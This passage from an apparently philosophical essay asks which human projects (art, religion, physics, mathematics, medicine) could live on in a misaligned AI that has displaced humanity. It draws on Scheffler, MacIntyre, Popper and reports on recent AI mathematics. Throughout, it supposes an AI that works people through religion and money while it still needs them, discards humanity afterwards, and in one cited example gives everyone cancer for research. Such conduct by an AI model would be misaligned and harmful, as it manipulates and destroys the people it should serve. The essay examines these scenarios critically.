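Chakrabarti argues more convincingly that art has lasted for thousands of years partly because it has so many uses, from binding communities to storing wealth. He suspects that an intelligence that had solved most of the interesting problems would turn to creating continually. But most of art's uses depend on other people, and a paperclip maximiser with no interesting problems left would still have paperclips to make.

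### Bonding and cheesecake

Ellen Dissanayake's *Roots and Route of the Artification Hypothesis* (2017) traces art to the care of babies. When our ancestors began to walk upright, the birth canal narrowed, and human babies came to be born early and helpless. Mothers everywhere talk to them in a sing-song voice, with exaggerated faces and repeated gestures. The babies coo and wriggle in response, and the exchange releases hormones in the mother that make her want to look after her child. According to Dissanayake, mothers formalise, repeat, exaggerate and elaborate ordinary signals, and adults do the same to speech, movement and objects when they sing, dance or decorate. She thinks doing this in ritual ceremonies bonded early human groups and eased people's anxiety, so she rejects the view that art is merely a by-product.

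A misaligned AI would have no babies to raise, and copies that shared a final goal could cooperate without being fond of one another. They would still have to get each other's attention and send unmistakable signals. Dissanayake describes how animals do this by stylising ordinary movements. For example, the head jerk a gull uses to pluck grass for its nest can become a threat. Engineers have solved the problem more simply. An Ethernet message traditionally begins with alternating ones and zeros that let the receiving computer synchronise its clock with the sender's. This pattern does for two computers roughly what a drumbeat does for dancers, but it has no appeal as music.

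Art would serve its traditional purposes only with a human audience. An AI that still needed people could write songs and films to earn money or to make people fond of it, and it might have to make them very good. It would lose this reason to make art once it could manage without people.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the by-product view of art in an article for The Independent. He writes that we evolved a taste for ripe fruit, the fats in nuts and meat, and fresh water, but not for strawberry cheesecake. We then invented cheesecake, which we enjoy because it delivers those sensations in huge doses. He suggests that art may be a similar technology for giving ourselves pleasure, and he has called music "auditory cheesecake".

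If Pinker is right, art served no function that an AI would need to fulfill in another way. But his view allows for an alien counterpart to art. If training left an AI with a taste for some pattern, it might produce ever purer examples of it. We would have no reason to expect to enjoy them, because the AI's pleasures, if it had any, would be different from ours.

### Beauty and humour

A sense of beauty might be useful even if art isn't. Mathematicians rely on it when they look for new results, and musical taste helps people coordinate and remember things. In the If Anyone Builds It essay on curiosity, Yudkowsky and Soares list this usefulness among the reasons people give for expecting an AI to share our values, but they think the hope is badly misplaced. They argue, much as they do about curiosity, that a mind can do the useful work without the feeling. For example, a chess player can win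 without a separate urge to protect pawns, and would probably play better without one.

This reply is less complete for beauty than for curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that calculating the value of information would replace curiosity, but they name no calculation that would replace a mathematician's taste. Someone who prefers an elegant conjecture seems to be partly guessing that it will lead to further results. An AI that couldn't try every conjecture would have to make similar guesses, and might also favour simplicity and symmetry. It could therefore have something like mathematical taste for as long as it did mathematics, but this would give it no reason to listen to music.

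Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that values some things for their own sake because preferring them once helped it during training. It might like a kind of symmetry that means nothing to us, or code that uses memory elegantly. That would be a sort of aesthetic sense, but it would not lead the AI to continue human art.

Yudkowsky and Soares are even less hopeful about humour. Scientists still debate what humour evolved to do. Miller, for example, thinks a sense of humour is the most sexually attractive kind of creativity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that its role must have depended on so many accidents of human prehistory that we shouldn't expect it to survive in an AI with very different goals. They consider that a tragedy in its own right. They think the AI might have a distant analogue of a sense of humour, but its jokes would make no sense to us.

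Their pessimism seems reasonable, though it is weakened a little by the fact that nobody knows what function humour serves, so nobody can show that an AI wouldn't need that function. But even if the function were useful, an AI would have reason to preserve humour only if there were no more efficient substitute, and most of art's proposed functions appear to have one.

### Religion and trust between strangers

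Dissanayake's theory also covers some of religion, since religious ceremonies are full of music, dance and costume. The best-known account of what religion does for large societies is *Big Gods* (2013), in which the psychologist Ara Norenzayan asks how people came to cooperate with strangers. In a small band everyone knows who cheats, but in a city a cheat can go unnoticed. He may behave better if he believes that a powerful god is watching and will punish him. Norenzayan argues that groups with such gods cooperated more, grew larger and spread their beliefs.

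Anyone can claim to fear a god, so believers look for proof that a liar would be reluctant to give, such as fasting, celibacy or giving away property. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested this idea in 2003 on 83 American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century. The religious communes tended to last longer if they demanded more of their members, but the secular ones did not, so demands alone don't seem to be enough to keep a commune going.

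Norenzayan's critics dispute that moralising gods came before large societies. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature*, using records of 414 societies, that these gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex. They retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers, including Norenzayan, showed that it had treated missing evidence as evidence that a society had no such gods. Whitehouse's group revised the data and again concluded that moralising gods had not driven the growth of complex societies. The dispute matters less for an AI than for historians, because belief in these gods could still have helped hold large societies together even if it arose later.

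Belief in watchful gods helps people cooperate with strangers, whose actions and intentions they can't see. Agents that could verify one another's promises, as Bostrom suggests AIs might, would gain nothing from fearing a god. Agents that couldn't verify promises might still leave deposits with a third party and lose them if they cheated. This would burden honest agents less than a religious practice such as fasting burdens believers, because honest agents would get their deposits back. Religion also comforts people who fear death. A misaligned AI would have reason to avoid being destroyed, but no obvious need for comfort.

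Many believers would object that they pray because God exists, not to promote trust or calm their nerves. A paperclip maximiser that took God's possible existence seriously would have reason to estimate how worshipping or neglecting God would affect the number of paperclips. This would be as difficult as reasoning about a possible simulator, since one possible god might punish what another rewarded.

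An AI that still depended on people would have a much more definite use for religion, because billions of people are religious. It could defend its plans with scripture or give money to clergy who favoured them. But it might not be a convincing preacher. It couldn't prove its commitment by fasting, because it never gets hungry, and its followers would struggle to check whether any other sacrifice had really hurt it. It would probably do better to work through human believers for as long as it needed people.

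### What models do without a task

The discussion so far has been about an AI that keeps only what serves its goals. But developers train current systems on an enormous amount of human writing, including poetry and scripture, rather than choosing each habit for its usefulness, so a system may acquire human interests that serve none of its goals. If a powerful AI grew out of such a system, it might keep writing hymns even if doing so didn't help it achieve anything else.

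Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025) describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were told little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 thirty-turn conversations, about 96 times each on average. The copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings, but they often drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. Anthropic said that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

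Scott Alexander has suggested that the model's slight spiritual leaning builds up as two copies respond to each other. If spirituality could be measured and each message were 10 per cent more spiritual than the last, the conversation would be about seventeen times as spiritual after thirty steps as it was at the start. An extreme result may therefore come from a weak disposition. The result also comes from only one model, from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

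The experiment shows that training can leave a model with a disposition that nobody planned, and that this can become obvious when the model has nothing else to do. It doesn't show that the model had an instrumental reason to discuss cosmic unity, because the copies had no task that the discussion could help with. Anthropic also ran tests in which models had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. In about 13 per cent of those interactions, the models reached the same spiritual themes within fifty turns, although this did nothing to help with the task.

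The objection from training therefore doesn't affect premise 4, but it could undermine premise 1, that the AI's final goals include no human project. As with curiosity, it matters whether an interest in spiritual matters is only a habit, which the AI might drop, or one of its final goals. We can't tell which it is by watching two models talk when they give up nothing by doing so. A more informative experiment would require the models to give up more and more of something else they reliably pursue in order to continue the conversation. If a model kept choosing the conversation even when it had to give up a lot, that would be some evidence that it valued the conversation for its own sake. The 13 per cent figure is weak evidence of this, since those models did depart from their tasks, but they may have drifted without comparing the task with the conversation.

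## Storing, using and continuing a project

An AI that had no use for hymns and no leftover habit of writing them might still keep a copy of every hymnal ever printed. Premise 5 of the argument from usefulness says that a project has an afterlife in an AI only if the AI continues it. Whether hymn-writing would have an afterlife in this case depends on that premise, which is hard to assess without knowing what counts as continuing a project.

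After a project's makers are gone, an agent can store, use or continue the project. It stores the project if it preserves the products in a form that a capable reader could still understand. It uses the project if it applies those products to an aim of its own. It continues the project if it takes up questions or tasks that earlier people left open and judges the results by standards derived from theirs. None of the philosophers discussed so far draws the distinction in these terms.

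A record can last for centuries without anyone using it. In 1229 a scribe finished a prayer book on old parchment from which someone had scraped several works by Archimedes. One of them, the *Method*, explains how Archimedes found his results, and historians know of no other copy. It lay under the prayers until the Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg recognised it in 1906. People can also use a project's results without continuing the project. A gunner who looks up the angle for his gun in a printed table applies mechanics without adding to it, and he need not care why shells follow curved paths. Physicists continue Isaac Newton's work by adding to mechanics, although few have read his *Principia*.

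An AI would probably keep records of many projects that it didn't continue, because text takes up little room. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million different books. At roughly one megabyte of plain text each, they would fit on five 30-terabyte hard drives weighing about 3.5 kilograms in total. The record-erasing AI in Scott Alexander's bleaker story would get only about 3,500 paperclips from these drives, compared with about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> from the whole earth. The drives would be worth keeping if the AI expected the books to increase its output by even a trillionth of a trillionth.

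Film, sound and detailed scans of objects need far more space, and the AI would have to copy everything again whenever its drives wore out. It might also delete the archive once it was sure it would never consult it. Some projects also leave poor records. Vaslav Nijinsky's choreography for *The Rite of Spring* was performed only a handful of times in 1913. For the Joffrey Ballet's 1987 revival, Millicent Hodson had to piece the steps together from sketches, reviews, notes on scores and dancers' memories, and nobody knows how accurate her reconstruction is.

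### The child who plays chess for sweets

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established human activity with goods internal to it. People achieve these goods by trying to meet the standards of excellence that partly define the activity. This extends both their abilities and their idea of its aims. Chess, farming, physics, history and painting are practices in this sense. Planting turnips and laying bricks are not practices, though they may be part of one.

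MacIntyre imagines an intelligent seven-year-old who wants sweets but doesn't want to learn chess. An adult offers the child some sweets for playing once a week and more for winning, and always plays at a level that makes winning difficult but possible. The child now plays to win, but as long as sweets are the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually come to enjoy what only chess and games like it can offer, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. After that, a child who cheats defeats only himself. Sweets are an external good, because the child could get them in many other ways.

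The child can cheat at chess because the sweets depend on what the adult believes. An AI that did physics only to control matter would have as much reason as any physicist to get the right answer, because if it faked its measurements, it would build turbines that didn't turn. But if it could build good turbines by trial and error, it could stop looking for an explanation of why they worked, just as the child could stop playing chess after discovering where the adult keeps the sweets.

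In biology, machine learning has already improved prediction without a matching gain in explanation. Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* describes how biologists divide the protein folding problem into three questions: which forces determine a protein's shape, how it folds so quickly, and how to predict its shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 only predicts the shape. Its training rewarded it mainly for placing atoms close to their true positions and did not require it to represent the mechanism of folding. Its predictions contributed to a Nobel Prize, but some biologists still complain that they have gained no deeper understanding of how proteins fold.

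Boge doesn't find this very worrying, because the designers knew what they were giving up and gained a lot of knowledge in return. The program may also have learned some of the physics. Two researchers gave it one sequence at a time along with a decoy structure, and found that its confidence closely tracked how near the decoy was to the real shape. They concluded that it had learned something like an energy function, which assigns the lowest values to the shapes that proteins take.

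AlphaFold2 predicts protein structures without explaining how proteins fold, and an AI that only wanted proteins of certain shapes might stop there too. It would investigate the folding mechanism if it expected this to help, for example by letting it predict what happens at temperatures for which it had no data. Explanations often help in this way, so an AI's physics would probably contain many of them.

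MacIntyre's definition also specifies a *human* activity, which would exclude even an AI that loved physics. Little should depend on that word, since he was writing about human virtues and had no reason to consider machines. His claim that the goals of a practice change over its history is more relevant. Painters, for example, have often changed their views on what a good portrait should do. A paperclip maximiser could keep revising its research plans, but it would judge every revision by the number of paperclips.

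Scheffler approaches the same subject through the wish to preserve things. He describes traditions as "human practices whose organizing purpose is to preserve what is valued" beyond a single lifetime or generation. One person can try to protect what she values after her death by writing a will, but a tradition has more people and resources for the task. Its participants can see themselves as custodians of values that will one day belong to their successors, and as heirs to the people before them.

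Scheffler holds that people who value something believe it is valuable, are liable to feel certain emotions about it, feel that those emotions are deserved, and treat facts about it as reasons to act. A museum guard who works only for his wages might protect the paintings without valuing them, while the curators and visitors do value them. An AI that kept scans of the paintings only as evidence about human beings would be like that guard, but with no curators or visitors left to value the paintings.

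This account fits a religious ceremony better than a science. A physicist who preserved Newton's mechanics exactly as Newton left it would be a poor physicist. Physicists mostly hand down a way of asking questions and testing the answers, and they expect their successors to discard many of their theories. An AI could discard those theories for equally good reasons, but that wouldn't make it a custodian of the questions.

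### Knowledge without a knower

The opposite view is that a body of knowledge can grow regardless of what its makers want. Karl Popper defends a similar view in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a 1967 lecture included in *Objective Knowledge* (1972). He distinguishes physical objects and mental states from the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Once someone has written a theory down, its content no longer depends on anyone believing it. Popper calls this "knowledge without a knowing subject".

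Popper supports the idea with two imagined disasters. In one, humanity loses all its machines and everything people have learned about using them, but libraries survive and people can still learn from books. In the other, the libraries are destroyed too. He thinks civilisation might recover after much suffering in the first disaster, but not for thousands of years in the second. He also imagines a computer that prints a long series of books of logarithm tables. The books are sent to libraries but are too cumbersome to use, and many of the figures may never be read. Popper says each figure is still objective knowledge, because somebody could read and understand it.

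In Karl Popper's account, the growth of knowledge begins with a problem. Someone proposes a tentative theory, others look for errors in it, and new problems emerge that nobody intended. For example, people invented the counting numbers but then had to discover the primes, and they still don't know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This process doesn't require the person who proposes a theory to love the subject.

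Plenty of human science fits this description, and the people who did it were still continuing science. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published his study of heat engines in 1824 partly because he thought Britain's better steam engines had made it more powerful than France. His work became a foundation of thermodynamics. William Gosset developed a statistical test for small samples while working for the Guinness brewery, which wanted better beer, and published it in 1908 under the name "Student". Many physicists went to Los Alamos because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

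A defender of MacIntyre can reply that other people cared about what these results meant. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson wanted to know why Carnot's argument worked, and Ronald Fisher turned Gosset's test into part of a general theory of statistics. MacIntyre allows that vicious people can excel at a practice, but says they rely on the virtues of others for the practice to flourish. A science can similarly support many members who work only for pay or for war. If a misaligned singleton did all the physics, nobody else would be left to take up the questions it dropped.

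Popper's account doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to choose which of the new problems to pursue. Suppose an AI has a theory of superconductors that correctly predicts the behaviour of everything it will ever build, but is slightly wrong about a material it will never need. A curious physicist would want to know why, while the AI would move on. Until then, their work might have been identical. So as long as the research was useful to the AI, its physics could pass every test of continuation that a reader of its papers could apply, and only the questions it didn't pursue would reveal its motives.

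A misaligned AI would continue physics for a while if continuing a project requires only new work that meets the project's standards. If it also requires caring about the project's own aims, the AI would only ever use physics, however much it discovered. The weaker requirement seems right for judging whether knowledge has grown, but the stronger one seems closer to what people mean when they hope somebody will carry on their work, because they usually want a successor who would stay interested in it.

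### What Baghdad took from the Greeks

*Greek Thought, Arabic Culture* (Dimitri Gutas, 1998) describes a society that took over some of another culture's projects and ignored others. From the middle of the eighth century to the end of the tenth, scholars in Baghdad translated into Arabic almost all the secular Greek books they could get, apart from literature and history. They translated works on mathematics, astronomy, medicine and all of Aristotelian philosophy, along with astrology, alchemy, military manuals and books on falconry. They did not translate Homer's epics, the tragedies of Sophocles or the histories of Herodotus and Thucydides.

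Gutas attributes the movement largely to the needs of the people who paid for it. The caliph al-Mansur had astrologers choose the day for founding Baghdad in 762, and he used astrology to present his dynasty's rule as ordained by the stars. His officials needed arithmetic and geometry to assess taxes and build canals. His successor al-Mahdi commissioned a translation of Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook of debate, at a time when Muslims were arguing about religion with Christians and others. Three wealthy brothers, the Banu Musa, reportedly paid a group of translators about 500 dinars a month.

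This is a poor match for selective inheritance, despite the initial resemblance. The translators took Aristotle's ethics and metaphysics as readily as his physics, so moral philosophy survived too. They also took astrology, which helped al-Mansur only because people believed in it. Baghdad did not give up literature or history either, since it had celebrated poets and historians of its own and little need of Greek ones.

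Several other explanations for the omission are plausible. The ninth-century Baghdad writer al-Jahiz thought that poetry loses its metre and beauty in translation, but prose can survive it. Greek tragedies were also full of pagan gods, and Arabic had no comparable theatre. In the early tenth century Abu Bishr Matta translated Aristotle's *Poetics*, a study of tragedy, for readers who had neither seen nor read one. He rendered "tragedy" as poetry of praise and "comedy" as poetry of insult. Later philosophers applied Aristotle's theory to Arabic verse.

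In the sciences, some people pursued knowledge well beyond its practical uses. Al-Khwarizmi wrote his ninth-century book on algebra for practical purposes such as dividing inheritances and measuring land, and later mathematicians developed algebra for its own sake. In the early eleventh century Ibn al-Haytham, working in Cairo, studied questions that didn't help with practical tasks such as collecting taxes. He criticised the Greek astronomer Ptolemy for contradicting his own principles, and he rejected the old theory that the eye sees by sending out rays.

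People who first wanted a science for its uses, or their successors, can come to continue it. But these people were already curious, as humans are, so their example gives little reason to expect the same of a paperclip maximiser. An AI that never became interested in the subject would be more like tax officials who used a science but had no successor like Ibn al-Haytham to continue it.

The plays that Baghdad's translators ignored survived because other people wanted them. Scribes in Constantinople were still copying Sophocles in the tenth century, and thanks to them we have seven of his more than one hundred plays complete. A singleton would have no neighbours to preserve what it did not want. But a medieval scribe needed weeks and a stack of animal skins to copy a book. An AI would need far less time and material, so it could keep many records that a medieval library could not.

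### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argues that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems.

Thurston gave an example from his own career. In the 1970s he rapidly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers somewhat like the pages of a book. Within a few years many mathematicians had left the field, and he heard that some were advising students to stay away because he was solving all its interesting problems. Thurston thought interesting questions remained. But his papers assumed a background that newcomers couldn't easily acquire, and he had been producing theorems when people also wanted to learn how he thought. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into explaining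 how he thought, and many others joined in.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an AI model it had not made public. No person could produce or read that much mathematics so quickly. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

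Much of this work remains unverified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in some proofs. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s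 AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

The most famous claims are unconfirmed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation, and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. It also lists a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Mathematicians usually need months or years to check results of this size. The Free Press Journal mentions a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a class of geometric objects, which also hadn't been independently verified at the time of the release.

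Even with a Lean proof, a person has to confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. One example, from outside the 722 manuscripts, is the solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid motion that OpenAI published in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

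Mathematicians disagree about what the release has done for their subject. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the Riemann result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release began a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better.

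The main objection would stand even if every proof were correct and clearly written. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration that Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed a few weeks before the release. They say that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that machine-made ideas will never be fully absorbed into mathematics unless people are willing to do this work, and that mathematicians will lose the "human transmission chain" that connects them.

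After the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced mathematics. Its statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, called for a science centred on human understanding. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the release seemed to have wiped out the research programmes of many young mathematicians. Thurston's colleagues once left foliations for a similar reason, but they could move to other fields, and OpenAI's model has worked on most of those fields.

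Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that took decades and runs to thousands of pages. It may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a defect. His example is a good one, but the people who classified the groups had at least understood their own parts of the proof, while a community interpreting a machine's proof has to start from the beginning.

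The manuscripts are already a record, and anyone can use a correctly formalised theorem without following its proof. On Popper's account, the manuscripts also continue mathematics wherever they are right, since they solve open problems and raise new ones. Several mathematicians suspect that the model thought of some of the problems itself, because they were so specialised or contradicted what experts expected. Thurston would still consider the work incomplete. Similarly, the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI calls the release the start of a process in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), because people still need time to understand the results and connect them with the rest of mathematics. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help them do this.

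It seems too strict to define the aim of mathematics as human understanding, since no AI could then continue mathematics after displacing humanity, even if it cared about theorems. Most mathematicians would probably accept that intelligent aliens who worked on the same problems, and wanted to understand the answers, were doing mathematics in the full sense. Thurston was contrasting understanding with the mere production of theorems, so he had no need to ask whether the one who understands must be human.

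A paperclip maximiser would understand a great deal of mathematics, since an idea that explains a hundred results saves working out each one separately. Unlike Thurston's mathematicians, though, it would stop at a correct proof that didn't explain why the result was true, if it needed only the answer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to understand why it was true, and some kept looking for a better proof.

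## Which projects could have an afterlife in such an AI

A paperclip maximiser could take physics much further than physicists have, while ignoring every question whose answer it didn't need. Even if we agree to call this continuing physics, a physicist alive today might wonder why she should care. The argument from usefulness borrows the idea of an afterlife from Scheffler, who was thinking of human successors. An AI can take the place of those successors only if it gives us what we hope to get from them.

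### What people want from their successors

On Scheffler's account, valuing something involves emotions and reasons to act as well as a belief that it is valuable. Most people would agree that beekeeping is worthwhile but give it no further thought, whereas a woman who values it cares whether her bees thrive. Scheffler said in the 3:AM interview *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value* that he is describing what it is to value something and has not tried to say what value itself is. His account therefore leaves open whether a theorem could be valuable in a universe where nobody valued it.

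A paperclip maximiser might not value even paperclips in this sense. It would treat facts about them as reasons to act, but it might have no emotions and no belief that paperclips were worth making. Scheffler says that a life without values would resemble that of a "wanton", Harry Frankfurt's term for an agent that acts on its desires and never evaluates them. The maximiser would carefully protect its desire for paperclips but have no interest in whether that desire was good, so it seems to be a wanton, though an unusually intelligent one. It would care even less about physics, which it would want only for the sake of paperclips.

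Scheffler also thinks that people want a personal relation to the future. If friends and relatives will outlive you, the world after your death can seem like "a party one had to leave early". Belonging to a nation or another community can have a similar effect. Even if nobody in it remembers you, you can think that you would still be socially at home if you somehow came back.

We want people who care about us to remember us, and an AI's records wouldn't satisfy that wish. An AI might preserve far more information about you than your grandchildren will, including all your letters, photographs and medical records. But credit agencies also keep detailed files on people, and few of us take comfort in knowing those files will outlive us. A physicist who returned to life in the AI's laboratory might recognise some of the equations, but she wouldn't be at home there, because the AI would find the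 matter in her body more useful than her company.

Scheffler thinks nonhuman persons would console us less than human successors, partly because we would lack a personal relation to the future. He also thinks we want human beings to survive even though their values will change, sometimes in ways we would dislike. A misaligned AI would leave us without successors who are human or who share our values.

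### Seven projects

Scheffler identifies two features that would make a project especially vulnerable if humanity were about to end. Its success may be a long way off, or its value may come from benefiting many people over a long period. Cancer research has both, because a cure may take decades to find and would be worth much less if everyone were about to die. Much social activism and infrastructure work has at least one.

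A misaligned AI could rescue a project whose only problem was that success was far off, by continuing it. The AI might, for example, prove a conjecture thousands of years after the last mathematician died. But it could do little for a project whose value depended on helping people, because it couldn't replace the people who were supposed to benefit.

These two features don't cover every vulnerable project. Scheffler adds creative work that needs an audience, and work meant to sustain a tradition or community. The table applies his account to seven projects. He discusses cancer research, but most of the other entries, and everything about AI, go beyond what he says.

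| Project | Is success far off? | Does its worth lie in lasting benefits to many people? | Would the AI continue it? | Would its point survive without people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | Yes | Yes | Not once it could manage without people | No |
| Bridge-building | Seldom | Yes | Yes, for its own traffic, until the designs stopped improving | Mostly not |
| Number theory | Often | Mostly not | An early survey, then as problems arose | Yes, if the point is to find truths |
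| Cosmology | Often | No | While the answers could change its plans | Yes, if the point is to find truths |
| Human history | Seldom | Partly | One thorough survey, as evidence about minds | In part, as knowledge of the past |
| Sacred music | Seldom | Partly | Not once it could manage without people | Not without worshippers |
| Ethics | Often | Partly | Only to predict others, cooperate with them or clarify its own goals | Only as knowledge, if there are moral truths |

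Bridge-building is the clearest case of a project that the AI would continue, and one of the clearest of a project that would lose its point. An engineer designs a bridge so that people can get to work or to a hospital. The AI would build bridges if it had ore to move across a gorge, and they might be much better than ours, but nobody the engineer had in mind would cross them. Premise 3 of the argument from usefulness is about what is useful to the AI, whereas most engineering matters to us because it is useful to people.

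Some engineers also care about structures for their own sake. A designer who wants to know how far a single bridge span can reach might get her answer from the AI, because it would also have reason to find out. In that respect, she is more like a mathematician than like an engineer who wants a bridge to shorten the drive to the hospital.

The AI would have less reason to continue medicine than bridge-building, and no reason to continue most medical work. It might study how cells repair their DNA in order to build machines that repair themselves, but human cancer would no longer exist once humans were gone. Alexandre Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI gives everyone cancer to help find a cure as fast as possible. That AI would violate premise 1, since curing cancer is its final goal. Although it would continue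 cancer research, today's cancer researchers would not regard it as their successor.

By contrast, questions in number theory and cosmology would have the same answers whether or not humans were alive, but the AI might have no reason to ask them. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is still open. An AI might settle it during an early survey of mathematics, or ignore it because nothing it wanted to build depended on the answer. The AI would have more reason to find out whether the universe will expand forever, since it would need to know that before planning its energy supply.

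Pure inquiry therefore best counts as a human project with an afterlife in a misaligned AI, but only while its questions overlap with the AI's own. Engineering could continue for longer, but it would count less as an afterlife of the human project.

History would partly continue, since the AI would want evidence about its own origin and about other civilisations. It might even read the work of Scheffler's expert on Bulgarian military history more thoroughly than he ever expected anyone to, though perhaps only briefly. But people also read history to find out how they came to live as they do, and no one would be left to do that.

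Ethics could survive as a body of knowledge if there are moral truths. But most people who study it also want somebody to act on the results, and an AI could work out exactly what justice required and then ignore it. Sacred music need not take long to succeed, since a choir can sing a new mass next Sunday. A believer may think that God hears the mass even if the church is empty, but she would hardly think that a machine without faith was worshipping when it played a recording.

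An AI could restore some of these projects by keeping people alive, perhaps because it thought distant agents would want it to. Medicine would then have patients to cure, and bridges would have commuters to use them. Whether this helped would depend on how those people lived. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, points out that few of us would want to sustain our values by creating future generations no matter how bad their lives were. If the AI treated people well and left them free to do their own work, the projects would have an afterlife in those people rather than in the AI.

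### How much depends on the future

All this assumes that projects need a future as much as Scheffler thinks. Frankfurt, Susan Wolf and Seana Shiffrin commented on his lectures at Berkeley, and two of the three doubted this claim.

Frankfurt thinks that people value music, friendship and creative activity partly for their intrinsic value. According to study questions on his comment, *How the Afterlife Matters* (Oxford University Press), he also thinks that painting pictures and writing novels would still be important if we stopped believing that anyone would come after us. If he is right, a misaligned AI would drop some of the projects that least need anyone to continue them. A string quartet that plays well tonight achieves most of its aim even if no one plays after it. Cancer research needs people in the future who can benefit from it, and the AI can't provide them by continuing the research.

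Scheffler suspects that artists tacitly rely on future audiences, but probably only some do. Masons began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, and their successors finished it in 1880. A mason who carved a pillar there needed other people to finish the building, while a street musician doesn't need anyone to finish a performance. Sacred music can be like either, depending on whether a composer mainly wants to move tonight's congregation or add to a liturgy that people will sing for centuries.

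Frankfurt also doubts that the desire for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler suggests. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures, reports his suggestion that we may have this desire only because of natural selection. Scheffler had already replied to a similar point about the desire for children. He says that an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that it isn't really love, and that the same goes for the desire to have some connection with the future. That reply shows that the desire could be genuine, but not that it is altruistic. If evolution made us want descendants, an AI would be a poor substitute for them, however good it was at physics.

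Wolf is more optimistic than Scheffler about the doomsday scenario. According to the same review, she accepts that the news would be disorienting and unsettling, but questions whether it would undercut our faith in the value of our projects. If she is right, a physicist could find her work worthwhile without an afterlife of any kind. A misaligned AI would then do less harm to the worth of what people do now, so its continuing some of that work would also do less good.

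Neither objection is strong for cancer research, which is hard to value apart from the patients it could help. They are strongest for the arts and some scholarship, and Scheffler is undecided about intellectual work.

According to a reader's notes, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), Shiffrin's comment "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?" generally agrees with Scheffler's conjecture but explains our dismay differently. She attributes it to the general loss of a human practice rather than the destruction of valuable projects. Her title suggests that the practice is valuing.

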